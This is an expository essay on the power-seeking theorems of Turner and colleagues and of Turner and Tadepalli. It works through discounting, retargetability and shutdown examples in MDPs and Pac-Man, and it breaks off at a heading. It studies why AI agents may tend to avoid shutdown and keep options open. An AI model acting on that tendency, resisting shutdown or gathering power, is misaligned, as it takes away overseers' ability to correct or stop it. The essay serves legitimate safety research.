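# Power-seeking theorems beyond optimal agents: discounting, imperfect choice and learned goals

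## What did the original theorems prove about farsighted optimal agents?

Power-seeking theorems give conditions under which an agent does better, for most of the goals it could have, by keeping its options open, staying in operation or gaining control over its surroundings. Before these theorems were proved, Steve Omohundro in 2008 and Nick Bostrom in 2014 argued that many of the same intermediate steps are useful for very different final goals, since resources and continued existence help with almost anything. Bostrom called this the instrumental convergence thesis. In a common example that goes back to Marvin Minsky, a machine told to prove the Riemann hypothesis turns the whole planet into computers to work on the proof.

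Other researchers thought this was anthropomorphism. Yann LeCun and Anthony Zador wrote in 2019 that AI never had to evolve and so never acquired the survival instinct behind the urge to dominate. Turner, Smith and colleagues (2021) approached the dispute without assuming any instincts. In *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, they considered every goal an agent might have in a given environment and asked for how many of those goals the best course of action avoids shutdown.

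### Agents, rewards and discounting

The theorems model the agent's environment as a Markov decision process, the standard model in reinforcement learning, where a system learns from rewards by trial and error. It has a finite set of states, a finite set of actions, and a rule that gives the probability of each next state based on the current state and action. These probabilities don't depend on how the agent reached the current state. A policy specifies one action for every state. A reward function assigns a number to every state, and the agent receives that number at each step it spends there.

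Each step of delay multiplies a reward's weight by the discount factor γ, a number between 0 and 1, so later rewards count for less. At γ = 0.9, a reward ten steps away keeps about 35% of its weight; at γ = 0.99, it keeps about 90%. The return is the discounted sum of all rewards, and an optimal policy earns the highest possible return from every state. As γ approaches 1, the farsighted limit, anything that happens only briefly stops mattering, and the long-run average reward determines which policies are best.

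In a made-up example, a machine starts in a state where it can choose "off" or "on". Choosing "off" leads to state d, where it remains forever. Choosing "on" leads to a holding state h for one step, after which the machine picks one of two final states, a or b, and remains there. The reward r(d) measures how well the goal is met in a world where the machine is off, and for some goals it is high. Suppose r(d) = 0.8, r(h) = 0, r(a) = 0.9 and r(b) = 0.2. Then "on" can lead to a slightly higher reward per step, but only after one step with no reward. An agent with discount factor γ = 0.5 does better to choose "off", and "on" becomes the better choice only once γ passes 8/9.

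The proofs depend on a different way of writing the return. For any policy and starting state, add up how often the agent visits each state, and discount each visit according to when it happens:

f(s) = Σ γᵗ · P(the agent is in state s at step t), summed over t = 0, 1, 2, …

This list of discounted counts, one for each state, is the policy's visit distribution, and its entries always add up to 1/(1−γ). At γ = 0.9 the total is 10. The "off" plan has a count of 1 for the start and 9 for d, while the plan "on, then a" has 1 for the start, 0.9 for h and 8.1 for a. The return is the sum of each state's count multiplied by its reward. The environment alone determines which visit distributions are possible, and the reward function only determines which of them is best. A claim about what most goals favour is therefore a claim about the structure of the set of possible visit distributions.

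### Counting reward functions

There are infinitely many reward functions, so "most" needs a definition. One could put a probability distribution over them, but then the answer depends on the distribution: someone certain that the goal rewards only d will conclude, correctly, that the machine should switch off. Turner and colleagues avoid the choice by sorting reward functions into orbits. The orbit of a reward function contains every reward function obtainable by handing out the same reward values to different states. Within each orbit they hold a sort of vote. Option B wins for "most" reward functions over option A when, for every reward function R,

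#{R′ in the orbit of R : B beats A} ≥ #{R′ in the orbit of R : A beats B}.

The simplest orbit in the shutdown example has five members, each of which gives a reward of 1 to one state and 0 to the other four. "On" is better at any γ strictly between 0 and 1 when the rewarded state is h, a or b, and "off" is better when it is d. The two choices tie when the rewarded state is the start, and ties are not counted, so the count is three to one in favor of "on".

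The definition requires the inequality to hold in every orbit, which is far more demanding than requiring a majority overall. It also applies when someone is uncertain about the goal, because the same permutations act on probability distributions over reward functions. If a distribution draws each state's reward independently from one common source, no permutation changes it. It is therefore the only member of its orbit, so the inequality must hold for that distribution itself.

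### When one branch copies another

The paper's option-keeping result holds at every discount factor. Its example is a fork with two nearly identical arms, each leading through a corridor to a pair of states. The agent can stay in either state of the right-hand pair, but in only one state of the left-hand pair. Anything the agent could do on the left, it could also do on the right, step for step, in different states.

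To state this exactly, let F(a) be the set of visit distributions open to an agent that takes action a at state s, and F(a′) the set for action a′. F(a) contains a copy of F(a′) if some pairwise exchange of states turns every member of F(a′) into a member of F(a), for all values of γ at once. Turner and colleagues prove that if F(a) contains such a copy, then for every γ from 0 to 1,

a is optimal at s ≥(most) a′ is optimal at s,

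provided that the agent can reach the states on either branch only by taking a or a′ (or an action with identical effects) at s. If, in addition, a offers some plan outside the copy that is the unique best plan for at least one reward function and discount factor, the reverse inequality fails for every γ strictly between 0 and 1, so the tendency is not an artefact of ties.

If a reward function makes left strictly better than right, exchanging the rewards of the twin states makes right strictly better. After the exchange, every left-hand plan has a twin on the right that earns exactly what the left-hand plan used to earn, while left can earn no more than right did before. A second exchange restores the original reward function, so each reward function that favours left has its own partner that favours right, and those favouring left can never outnumber those favouring right. The proviso about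 reaching the two branches is needed because, if some other action also led into the twin states, the exchange could improve that action too, and it might become better than both.

The shutdown example fails the test because the "off" plan enters its final state at once, whereas every "on" plan passes through h first, and no relabelling of states removes that extra step. If the machine could idle in h indefinitely, swapping d and h would make the plan "on, then idle" match "off" exactly, and the theorem would apply at every discount factor. The condition therefore requires matching timing as well as a richer set of final outcomes, and the paper describes the required symmetries as hard to satisfy.

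### Long-run cycles in the farsighted limit

The companion result drops the requirement on timing. Multiplying a visit distribution by (1−γ) makes its entries add up to 1, and as γ approaches 1, they approach the share of time the agent spends in each state in the long run. Turner and colleagues call these shares a recurrent state distribution, here called a "long-run pattern". Brief visits don't affect this pattern, so state h drops out. In the shutdown example, "off" yields one pattern, with all time in d, and "on" yields two, with all time in a or all time in b.

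Now let D and D′ be two sets of long-run patterns that the agent can bring about from s. Suppose that D contains a copy of D′, and that no other pattern that could be uniquely best shares a state with any pattern in either set. Then

some pattern in D has the highest average reward ≥(most) some pattern in D′ has the highest average reward.

The reverse fails if D also contains a pattern, outside the copy, that is uniquely best for some reward function. In the example, exchanging d and a turns "off" into one of the two "on" patterns and leaves b over, so the theorem applies. Direct counting gives a more precise result. If the five states have five different rewards, there are 120 ways to assign them, and in 80 of these the highest of the three final rewards falls on a or b. The 2021 definition of "most" cannot express that two-to-one margin. The paper's discussion raises the question of whether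 a theorem that holds for a million different exchanges gives a stronger tendency than one that holds for a single exchange.

The paper's best-known claim, about shutdown, follows from this result. If an agent can settle permanently in at least two different states, then for any one of those states, most reward functions give at least as much average reward for ending up somewhere else. With three such states, the tendency is strict. Models of an agent's task often represent shutdown as a terminal state, which the agent can't leave, so an agent that should end up elsewhere must never enter it. Turner and colleagues apply this to the video game Pac-Man with its score removed. In the position they consider, moving left leads to immediate death by ghost and a single "game over" screen, while other moves keep thousands of long-run patterns within reach. Most reward functions over the game's states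 favour staying alive, although hardly any of them resemble the real score.

The argument requires shutdown to be one outcome among many, and whoever builds the model decides whether it is. If the off switch in the small example let the machine choose among three final states instead of one, the same counting would favour "off" by three to two. The theorem also concerns where an agent ends up more than what it does first, since the agent may pass through any state that it can leave again. It supports a conclusion about the agent's next action only when two actions lead to separate sets of long-run patterns and taking either action rules out the other's set. The authors think such choices are common wherever actions are irreversible, which seems right for shutdown.

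The theorem covers agents that maximize average reward, which is the limiting case as the discount factor γ approaches 1. The abstract, like the usual summary of the theorem, goes further and describes optimal policies as heading for larger sets of terminal states "when the discount rate is sufficiently close to 1". The paper leaves it to future work to connect the theorem to optimal behaviour at discount factors just below 1. In the shutdown example, for any fixed rewards with r(d) different from the better of r(a) and r(b), the agent chooses as it would in the limit once γ is above some threshold. This threshold depends on the rewards. With r(d) = 0.8 and r(h) = 0, it is 8/9 when the better final reward is 0.9 and about 0.988 when the better final reward is 0.81. No single value below 1 works for every reward function, and at moderate γ the majority can fail in some orbits.

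### What "power" means

In the paper, the POWER of a state is the optimal return from that state minus the state's own reward, averaged over a distribution of reward functions and rescaled to stay finite as γ approaches 1: POWER(s, γ) = ((1−γ)/γ) · E[V*(s, γ) − R(s)], where V* is the optimal return. One action seeks power relative to another if the expected POWER of the next state is at least as high under the first action as under the second.

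With independent uniform rewards between 0 and 1, state d in the shutdown example has POWER 1/2, the average of one draw, and state h has POWER 2/3, the average of the better of two draws. Both values hold at every γ, so "on" always seeks power here. The option-keeping and long-run results have counterparts for POWER. The gap just described does not arise for POWER because it varies continuously with γ, so an action that strictly seeks power in the farsighted limit also does so when γ is close enough to 1.

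An action can lead to more POWER than the alternative and still be optimal for only a minority of reward functions. The paper's appendix gives an example with uniform rewards in the farsighted limit. One action leads to a state with POWER 3/4 and another to a state with POWER 2/3, yet the first action is optimal for only a third of reward functions. The higher-POWER state can reach every long-run outcome that could be best from the lower-POWER state, and others, but for most reward functions going there is a detour. The two measures can disagree because POWER averages how much value an agent can achieve, while counting the reward functions for which an action is optimal ignores how much better that action is.

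### How often "on" is optimal

For the shutdown example one can compute exactly how the pull towards "on" depends on the discount factor. Both choices begin in the same state, so its reward cancels. What remains is

- for "off": γ · r(d) / (1−γ)
- for "on": γ · r(h) + γ² · max(r(a), r(b)) / (1−γ)

Divide both by γ/(1−γ). "Off" is then worth r(d), and "on" is worth

X = (1−γ) · r(h) + γ · max(r(a), r(b)).

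The holding state has weight 1−γ and the better final state has weight γ. Let the four rewards be independent and uniform on the interval from 0 to 1. X is a weighted average of numbers in that interval, so it lies there too. For a uniform r(d), the chance of falling below any given number x in the interval is simply x. The chance that "on" is optimal is therefore the average value of X. A single uniform reward averages 1/2. The larger of two falls below x with probability x², which gives it the density 2x and an average of 2/3. Hence

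P("on" is optimal) = (1−γ) · 1/2 + γ · 2/3 = 1/2 + γ/6.

At γ = 0, only the next state counts, so the agent compares r(d) with r(h) and chooses h with probability 1/2. That probability rises to about 0.58 at γ = 0.5 and 0.65 at γ = 0.9, and approaches 2/3 as γ approaches 1. The limit is the same whenever the states' rewards are drawn independently from the same continuous distribution, because each of the three final states is then equally likely to be the best. The linear increase from 1/2 to 2/3, however, depends on that distribution being uniform.

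Variants of the example show that the tendency comes from the extra choice "on" offers, not from survival itself. With only one final state behind "on", the probability that "on" is optimal is 1/2 at every discount factor. With n final states, it is (1−γ)/2 + γ · n/(n+1), so ten final states give 10/11 as γ approaches 1. For a discounting agent, the probability stays below (1+γ)/2 however many final states there are, because the holding state's reward keeps its weight of 1−γ. With two final states, the advantage over 1/2 shrinks from γ/6 to γᵏ/6 if the choice comes only after k holding steps, each in a different state. At γ = 0.9 and ten steps, the probability that "on" is optimal is about 0.56. If the machine may idle in h, the change that brought the example under the option-keeping theorem, the probability is 1/2 + γ/4.

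A preference of two to one, at best, is far from the certainty that the word "theorem" can suggest. The large margins in the Pac-Man case come from an environment with thousands of final outcomes and an agent that does not discount.

### Two idealizations

These results concern an optimal agent, which knows its environment completely and always finds the best policy. Turner and colleagues acknowledge that learned policies are rarely optimal and that most real tasks hide part of the state from the agent. They expected the main conclusions to carry over to such cases but did not prove it. One of their own examples suggests some caution. From one state, the actions divide evenly between two final outcomes. From another, three final outcomes are possible, but two of them each require one exact action out of 10 to the power 10¹⁰. An optimal agent has more power in the second state, but an agent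 that learns by trial and error will in practice never find those two actions, so it is better off in the first. Turner and Tadepalli (2022) point out that trained agents need not be even approximately optimal for their reward, so they replace optimality with a weaker property, retargetability.

The other idealization is that the agent could have any reward function. The theorems count every permutation of the reward values within an orbit equally, however strange the resulting goal, though the paper acknowledges in a footnote that people may be more likely to specify some reward functions in an orbit than others. Designers try to write good reward functions, and training selects among goals based on what an agent did in the situations it met. The paper argues that it may still be hard to specify a reward function that does not favour harmful power-seeking. That may be true, but it is a claim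 about designers and training processes that cannot be established by counting permutations.

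## What property replaces optimality?

Turner and Tadepalli (2022), in *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power*, return to the Pac-Man position of the earlier paper and cut it down to three final outcomes. Pac-Man can die to a nearby ghost, or he can stay alive and end up with either an apple or a cherry. A utility function gives each outcome a number, and an optimal agent brings about the outcome with the highest one. There are six ways to hand out the numbers 10, 5 and 0:

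| Death | Apple | Cherry | Best outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 5 | 0 | death |
| 5 | 10 | 0 | apple |
| 0 | 5 | 10 | cherry |
| 10 | 0 | 5 | death |
| 0 | 10 | 5 | apple |
| 5 | 0 | 10 | cherry |

Four of the six utility functions favour survival. The rows fall into two groups of three, and the top row of each group makes death best. Swapping death's number with the apple's in the top row gives the second row, and swapping it with the cherry's instead gives the third. So every utility function that favours death has two partners of its own that favour survival.

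This argument only requires the agent's choice to move when the numbers move, even if the agent doesn't pick the highest number. Turner and Tadepalli therefore describe a decision procedure purely by its outputs, using p(X | θ), the probability that the agent brings about an outcome in the set X when the procedure runs with parameter θ. The parameter is usually a utility or reward function, but it can be anything that permutations rearrange. In one of their examples, the parameter is a whole number from 1 to 6, and the procedure sends Pac-Man to the ghost if the number is 1 and to the fruit otherwise. Swapping 1 with any other number changes the outcome from death to survival, so five of the six settings favour survival, although the procedure uses no utilities.

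### Retargetability

Let A and B be two sets of outcomes, here death and the two fruits. A procedure is simply retargetable from A to B if there is one permutation φ such that, for every parameter θ,

if p(A | θ) > p(B | θ), then p(A | φ·θ) < p(B | φ·θ).

One fixed rearrangement thus overturns every choice of A but need not overturn every choice of B. For example, swapping the numbers of death and the apple does not lead to death being chosen when the cherry has the 10. So in every orbit at least as many parameters favour B as favour A, which is what "most" meant in the 2021 theorems.

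A stronger majority takes more permutations. A procedure is n-fold retargetable from A to B if, for each orbit, one can choose n permutations φ₁, …, φₙ that meet these conditions for every parameter θ in the orbit that favours A:

1. Each φᵢ·θ favours B.
2. Each φᵢ·θ is itself an allowed parameter.
3. Two different permutations never lead to the same parameter, even if they start from different parameters that favour A.

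Requiring the new parameters to be allowed matters when the goals come from a restricted list. If designers would only ever write certain reward functions, a permutation that turns one of them into a function outside the list is no evidence about the functions on it.

Turner and Tadepalli prove that an n-fold retargetable procedure has an n-fold majority: in every orbit, at least n times as many parameters favour B over A as favour A over B, leaving out ties. The proof is a count. Take any orbit and suppose that m of its parameters favour A. Apply φ₁ to all of them. A permutation never sends two different parameters to the same place, so this gives m different parameters, and each of them is allowed and favours B. Applying φ₂ gives another m, none of which occurred in the first batch, because different permutations never lead to the same parameter. After all n permutations there are nm different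 parameters that favour B. The orbit may hold more of these but cannot hold fewer, so B wins at least

nm / (nm + m) = n / (n + 1)

of the untied cases.

In the farsighted limit of the shutdown example, only the final states d, a and b matter, and there are two suitable permutations. One swaps the rewards of d and a, and the other swaps those of d and b. That gives n = 2 and a share of at least two-thirds, which matches the 80 out of 120 arrangements counted directly earlier. More exchanges do mean a stronger tendency, a question the 2021 paper had left open. If one branch contains 500 copies of what the other offers, at least 500 times as many reward functions favour the first branch.

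The new parameters must all be different, because otherwise the same parameter could be counted more than once. In an example from the paper's appendix, the parameter assigns the numbers 1, 2 and 3 to three outcomes. The rule favours A for three of the six arrangements and B for the other three, and swapping any two numbers reverses the choice. Each arrangement that favours A can therefore be paired with two that favour B. This does not give B a two-to-one majority, because the pairings count each of the three arrangements that favour B twice.

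These majorities have two further features that the word "most" can hide. The vote compares probabilities without regard to the size of the gap, so a procedure that is slightly more likely to choose B counts as fully for B as one that is certain to. And the majorities need not add up to a ranking. In the discussion under the online post that announced the paper, *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power*, one commenter gave this table of scores for three options under three parameters:

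| | Parameter 1 | Parameter 2 | Parameter 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Option 1 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| Option 2 | 3 | 1 | 2 |
| Option 3 | 2 | 3 | 1 |

Option 1 beats option 2 under two of the three parameters, option 2 beats option 3 under two, and option 3 beats option 1 under two. The commenter later noted that such cycles cannot arise when the scores take only two values, as when a score records only whether a set contains an optimal plan. For procedures that choose with varying probabilities, a majority for B over A may not imply anything about a third option.

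### Why more options are not enough

Checking retargetability directly would mean running the procedure on every parameter, so it is easier to check a condition on the options themselves. When outcomes depend on chance, a plan leads to a lottery, which is a list of the probabilities of each outcome. With three outcomes, (1, 0, 0) means that outcome 1 is certain. Visit distributions can also serve as these lists, so the framework covers the plans of the 2021 theorems.

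B contains n copies of A if there are n relabellings of the outcomes, φ₁ to φₙ, where each φᵢ turns A into a part Bᵢ of B and leaves every other part Bⱼ unchanged. Each relabelling must also consist only of swaps, so that applying it twice restores the original labels. In the Pac-Man case, swapping death with the apple turns {death} into {apple} and leaves {cherry} unchanged, while swapping death with the cherry turns {death} into {cherry} and leaves {apple} unchanged. The set {apple, cherry} therefore contains two copies of {death}.

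It is tempting to shorten this to "B has more options than A", but that is a different condition and it does not suffice. Turner's counterexample has three outcomes and these two sets of plans:

A = {(1, 0, 0)}

B = {(0, 0.3, 0.7), (0, 0.7, 0.3)}

B offers twice as many plans as A and can lead to twice as many outcomes. But B contains no copy of A, because no relabelling of outcomes turns a certainty into a 70–30 gamble. The utilities 10, 9 and 0 can be assigned to the three outcomes in six ways. If outcome 1 gets 10, the better plan in B is worth only 6.3. If outcome 1 gets 9, the better plan in B is worth 7. B is better only when outcome 1 gets 0, so an optimal agent prefers A in four of the six assignments.

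But with utilities of 10, 5 and 0, B wins four of the six. Which side has the majority depends on the utilities, so neither has one in every orbit. Adding a million more mixtures to B, with odds between 30–70 and 70–30, would not change any of these votes, because no such mixture does better than the better of B's two existing plans.

In Pac-Man, then, survival has its majority because the agent can get either fruit as surely as it can get the ghost. This requirement seems to seriously restrict applying the theorem to shutdown, because switching a machine off has a fairly certain result, whereas most of what it could do by staying on is a gamble to some degree. A relabelling that matches the two exactly will often not exist, and then the theorem does not apply. The tendency may still exist, as it does for the utilities 10, 5 and 0, but showing it requires a different argument.

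### Rules that depend only on expected utility

A plan's expected utility is the sum of its outcomes' utilities, each multiplied by that outcome's probability. Turner and Tadepalli consider every rule for which the probability of choosing a plan from a set X depends only on the expected utilities of the plans in X and of the plans in C, the set of all plans open to the agent. Under such a rule, a plan's outcomes affect the choice only through their utilities.

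Their general result is that if B contains n copies of A, and each of the relabellings also maps the menu C onto itself, then every rule of this kind has an n-fold majority for B over A.

The proof uses two facts. If one relabels the outcomes in the plans and in the utility function in the same way, every expected utility stays the same, because it is the same sum with its terms in a different order. The menu as a whole stays the same too, by assumption. So the agent is exactly as likely to choose from A under u as it is to choose from Bᵢ under φᵢ·u. The other fact is that an agent is at least as likely to choose from a set as from a part of that set. Suppose, then, that A wins under some utility function u. It follows that

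p(B | φᵢ·u) ≥ p(Bᵢ | φᵢ·u) = p(A | u) > p(B | u) ≥ p(Bᵢ | u) = p(A | φᵢ·u).

Reading from one end to the other, B wins under φᵢ·u.

The partners must also be different. Suppose that they are not, and that φ₁ applied to u and φ₂ applied to v give the same function w, where A wins under both u and v. Since φ₁ turns w back into u and leaves B₂ alone,

p(A | v) = p(B₂ | w) = p(B₂ | u) ≤ p(B | u) < p(A | u).

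The same steps with u and v swapped give p(A | u) < p(A | v). The two inequalities cannot both hold, so the partners never coincide, and the counting proof applies.

The condition on the menu has the same purpose as the 2021 proviso that no other action may lead into the twin states. Suppose that an agent can choose outcome 1 for certain, outcome 2 for certain, or a mixed plan that gives outcome 2 with probability 0.8 and outcome 3 with probability 0.2. Let A contain only the first option and B only the second. Swapping outcomes 1 and 2 turns A into B, but it turns the mixed plan into one that is not on the menu. If utilities of 10, 9 and 0 are assigned to the outcomes in all six possible ways, A is optimal in three arrangements and B in two. Without the mixed plan, each would be optimal in three, but when outcome 3 has utility 10 and outcome 2 has utility 9, the mixed plan is worth 9.2 and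 beats B.

Turner and Tadepalli show that a range of familiar rules meet the definition. They work out four of them for Pac-Man with the utilities 10, 5 and 0, and the counts for the others follow from the definitions:

| Rule | How the agent chooses | Favour survival | Favour death | Tied |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maximizing | the highest expected utility | 4 | 2 | 0 |
| Minimizing | the lowest expected utility | 4 | 2 | 0 |
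| Boltzmann-rational, temperature 1 | with probability proportional to the exponential of expected utility divided by the temperature | 4 | 2 | 0 |
| Satisficing, threshold 3 | at random among plans that reach the threshold | 2 | 0 | 4 |
| Best of k, with k = 2 | draws k plans at random and takes the best | 4 | 2 | 0 |
| Quantilizing, top half, uniform base | at random from the top half of the menu, all plans starting with equal weight | 4 | 2 | 0 |
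| Uniformly random | every outcome equally likely | 6 | 0 | 0 |

The satisficer qualifies even though it usually favors neither death nor fruit. In four arrangements, death and one of the fruits both reach the threshold, so the satisficer is equally likely to choose either, and the definition doesn't count ties.

Indefinitely many other decision rules qualify. An agent could pick the plan whose expected utility is closest to 7, or toss a coin to decide whether to satisfice or maximize, since the mixture still depends only on expected utilities. Turner's post on the paper accordingly describes the earlier focus on optimal policies as "a red herring for alignment".

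### Rules that escape

A rule that always sends Pac-Man to the ghost has p(A | θ) = 1 for every θ. No permutation of θ changes that choice, so the rule cannot be retargeted away from death. The general theorem does not cover this rule because the rule selects an option by its identity, regardless of its value.

A rule that always picks the apple is just as rigid, but it still counts as retargetable from death to fruit, because the definition only restricts parameters that favour death and this rule has none. The uniformly random rule qualifies for the same reason. The name "retargetable" is therefore somewhat misleading, since it technically includes procedures that no change of goal can influence.

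A rule can also escape the theorem without being completely rigid. Suppose an agent maximizes utility but always adds a bonus of 4 to the value of death. With utilities of 10, 5 and 0, survival still wins four of the six arrangements. With utilities of 1, 0.5 and 0, the bonus makes death win all six. The theorem's conclusion is therefore false for this agent, because the bonus breaks the majority in orbits where the utilities are close together, though a bonus for fruit would not have this effect.

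Some parameters cannot be retargeted because permutations leave them unchanged. A utility function that gives every outcome the same value is the only member of its orbit, so if the procedure favours A for that function, no other member can offset it. Turner and Tadepalli therefore exclude the all-zero reward function from their discussion of trained agents, because an agent that gets no reward signal in training tends to stay where it starts.

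### A count of options, not a motive

The minimizer in the table picks the outcome with the lowest utility. Minimizing u is the same as maximizing −u, and the orbit of −u contains the same majority for survival as any other orbit. The uniformly random chooser stays alive with probability 2/3 under every parameter. Both usually avoid the ghost because two of the three possible outcomes require staying alive, not because they value survival or want options.

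The paper calls the move towards the fruit power-seeking because a living Pac-Man keeps more options than a dead one. The term describes where the path leads, and the theorem does not support the idea that the agent has a drive for power. For some safety purposes the difference hardly matters, since a machine that avoids its off switch only because the switch is not on its way is still avoiding it. But the theorem's breadth is not evidence that many kinds of agent share a survival instinct, because that breadth comes from assuming so little about why the agent chooses what it does.

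The set-up no longer requires the agent to choose its outcome optimally, but it still assumes that the agent can reach whatever outcome it chooses. The random chooser picks a final outcome at random and then competently brings it about, which is very different from picking each action at random. Turner and Tadepalli compare this to the difference between driving to a randomly chosen destination and turning the steering wheel at random. A Pac-Man that moves at random will probably run into a ghost early on.

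Dropping optimality also doesn't change what "most" means. This fits the expectation in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026) that many remarks about the 2021 theorem carry over to its extensions. An n-fold majority can be read as a probability only if one considers the members of an orbit equally likely.

The result also depends on what the parameter assigns values to. Turner and Tadepalli look at the first move in *Montezuma's Revenge*, an Atari adventure game with five possible actions, and suppose that the player dies unless it climbs down the ladder. If the parameter assigns values to actions, a retargetable procedure leads to death for most parameters, because four of the five actions are fatal. If it assigns values to what the player sees much later in the game, most parameters lead to survival, because the player has to climb down the ladder to reach nearly everything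 it could value. Turner and Tadepalli consider procedures that are retargetable only over actions less worrying and also less useful, which is plausible, since people generally want to direct a capable system towards results. But the same theorem covers both cases, so whoever applies it has to know beforehand which kind of agent they are dealing with.

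## Do the extended theorems hold at every discount factor?

The 2022 theorem about expected utility does not include a discount factor γ. But for an agent that discounts, the plans being compared are visit distributions, which change with γ. The theorem therefore holds at a given γ if the visit distributions at that γ contain the required copies.

Doubts about γ predate both papers. *Clarifying Power-Seeking and Instrumental Convergence* (TurnTrout, 2019), a post by Alexander Turner under his online name, softened the claims of an earlier post. It kept the claim that most agents stay alive in Pac-Man, "but only in the limit of farsightedness". One reader took farsightedness to mean how far ahead an agent can see. TurnTrout replied that it meant the discount factor, and that the theorems assume an agent that finds the best policy for its γ, however distant the consequences. That assumption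 doesn't fit an agent that can plan only a few steps ahead.

### Why the copies appear only in the limit

In the shutdown example, the start state contributes the same amount to every plan's return. Leaving it out and multiplying the remaining visit counts by (1−γ) gives:

| Plan | d | h | a | b |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "off" | γ | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| "on", then a | 0 | γ(1−γ) | γ² | 0 |
| "on", then b | 0 | γ(1−γ) | 0 | γ² |

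A relabelling moves numbers from one column to another but cannot split or merge them. At γ = 0.9, "off" has a single entry of 0.9, while each "on" plan has entries of 0.09 and 0.81, so no relabelling turns one into the other. At γ = 0.99, "off" has 0.99 and each "on" plan has 0.0099 and 0.9801. These entries are closer to matching, but the definition requires an exact match. Turner and colleagues leave "almost similar" sets of long-run patterns to future work.

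As γ approaches 1, the entry for h shrinks to 0 and the other entries grow to 1. In the limit, each of the three plans puts all its weight on one of d, a and b, and swapping d with a or b gives the two copies of "off" used earlier. Both swaps map the menu onto itself, so the two-fold majority holds for every rule that depends only on these long-run averages.

A copy also exists at the opposite extreme, as γ approaches 0, where swapping d with h turns "off" into "on". No copy exists between the two extremes.

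If an environment has finitely many states and actions, the copies cannot be missing at low γ and then appear once γ is high enough. Turner and colleagues prove that each visit count is a ratio of two polynomials in γ, and two such ratios that agree at infinitely many values of γ agree at all of them. A finite environment has only finitely many policies and relabellings to match up, so a copy that exists throughout some range of γ, however narrow, exists at every γ between 0 and 1. Any other copy exists at a few isolated values at most.

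### One orbit in full

A missing copy does not prove that the majority is missing too. To find out, give d, h, a and b the rewards 0, 200, 219 and 220 in all 24 possible ways. As before, "off" is worth r(d), and "on" is worth (1−γ) · r(h) + γ · max(r(a), r(b)). It makes no difference which of a and b has the larger reward, so each row of this table stands for two cases:

| r(d) | r(h) | Better of r(a) and r(b) | "On" is optimal |
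|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 200 | 220 | always |
| 0 | 219 | 220 | always |
| 0 | 220 | 219 | always |
| 200 | 0 | 220 | if γ is above 10/11, about 0.909 |
| 200 | 219 | 220 | always |
| 200 | 220 | 219 | always |
| 219 | 0 | 220 | if γ is above 219/220, about 0.995 |
| 219 | 200 | 220 | if γ is above 0.95 |
| 219 | 220 | 200 | if γ is below 0.05 |
| 220 | 0 | 219 | never |
| 220 | 200 | 219 | never |
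| 220 | 219 | 200 | never |

Adding up the cases gives these totals:

| Discount factor | "On" optimal | "Off" optimal |
|---|---|---|
| below 0.05 | 12 | 12 |
| 0.05 to 0.909 (for example 0.9) | 10 | 14 |
| 0.909 to 0.95 | 12 | 12 |
| 0.95 to 0.995 (for example 0.99) | 14 | 10 |
| above 0.995 (for example 0.999) | 16 | 8 |

At γ = 0.9, "off" has the majority. The two-to-one majority for "on" only arrives at about 0.995.

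The row with r(d) = 219 and r(h) = 200 shows why. By choosing "on", the agent loses 19 during its one step in h and then gains 1 at every later step. Discounted to the step in h, these gains total γ/(1−γ), which is 9 at γ = 0.9 and 99 at γ = 0.99, so they make up for the loss at γ = 0.99 but not at γ = 0.9. When r(h) is 0, the loss is 219, so γ has to be higher still.

A procedure that is retargetable from "off" to "on" never chooses "on" for only a minority of the reward functions in an orbit. Optimal choice at γ = 0.9 chooses "on" for only 10 of the 24 in this orbit, so the orbit also shows that optimal choice is not retargetable from "off" to "on" at that discount factor. An agent that minimizes its return at γ = 0.9 chooses "on" for 18 of the same 24, although in Pac-Man the two rules gave identical counts.

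Such orbits exist at every discount factor γ below 1. "Off" again wins by 14 to 10 when the lowest reward is 0, the second-lowest is above γ, the third is close enough to 1, and the highest is 1. In any single orbit with four different rewards, the vote does settle at 16 to 8 once γ is high enough, but how high depends on the orbit.

For this example, that answers the question the 2021 paper left for future work about how its average-reward result relates to optimal behaviour at γ close to 1. The paper states only as a conjecture that optimal policies at γ ≈ 1 tend to seek power by accumulating resources.

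### Why the average still favours "on"

With independent uniform rewards, "on" is optimal with probability 1/2 + γ/6, which is 0.65 at γ = 0.9. In the orbit above, "on" is optimal for only 10 of the 24 arrangements, a share of about 0.42. The two figures are consistent because the rewards are drawn independently from the same distribution. Given the four reward values, all 24 arrangements are therefore equally likely, so the overall probability is the average of the shares across all orbits.

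Call the four values w₁ < w₂ < w₃ < w₄. "On" wins all six cases in which d has the lowest reward, and four of the six in which d has w₂, because there both r(h) and the better final reward exceed r(d). "Off" wins all six cases in which d has the highest reward. That leaves eight cases, in four pairs, whose result depends on γ and on the spacing of the values. For uniform rewards, the chances that "on" wins them are:

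| r(d) | r(h) | Chance that "on" is optimal |
|---|---|---|
| w₂ | w₁ | 1 − (1−γ)² |
| w₃ | w₁ | γ² |
| w₃ | w₂ | γ |
| w₃ | w₄ | 1 − γ |

These chances add up to 1 + 2γ. Each counts for two cases, so "on" wins an average of 10 + 2(1 + 2γ) = 12 + 4γ of the 24 cases, a fraction of 1/2 + γ/6. At γ = 0.9 the average is 15.6 cases. Individual orbits range from 10 to 18, and the one above is among the worst.

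Such orbits are also rare if rewards are uniformly distributed. For γ of at least 1/2, the chance of drawing an orbit in which "off" has the majority is (1−γ)³, or one in eight at γ = 0.5 and one in a thousand at γ = 0.9. The theorem's conclusion is false at these discount factors because it has to hold in every orbit, but the tendency it describes still holds in nearly all of them.

How reassuring (or worrying) that is depends on which goals are likely. At high γ, the exceptional orbits have one reward far below the others and two top rewards that are very close together. Goals that make most situations about equally good and one terrible don't seem far-fetched. An agent with such a goal gains little from choosing between good final states and may lose a lot by passing through a bad one. If such goals are common, the figure of one in a thousand is far too low. So for a discounting agent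 we still need to know how goals are distributed, which counting within every orbit was supposed to make unnecessary.

Turner and colleagues prove, however, that for any reward function and any two discount factors strictly between 0 and 1, another reward function has the same optimal policies at the second discount factor as the original has at the first. With r(d) = 219, r(h) = 0, r(a) = 220 and r(b) = 200, an agent at γ = 0.999 chooses "on" and one at γ = 0.9 chooses "off". Raising r(h) to 217.8 makes the agent at γ = 0.9 choose "on" as well. But this changes the set of reward values, so the new function belongs to a different orbit, and the result does not help count how many reward functions in the original orbit favour each choice.

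### Delaying shutdown by one step

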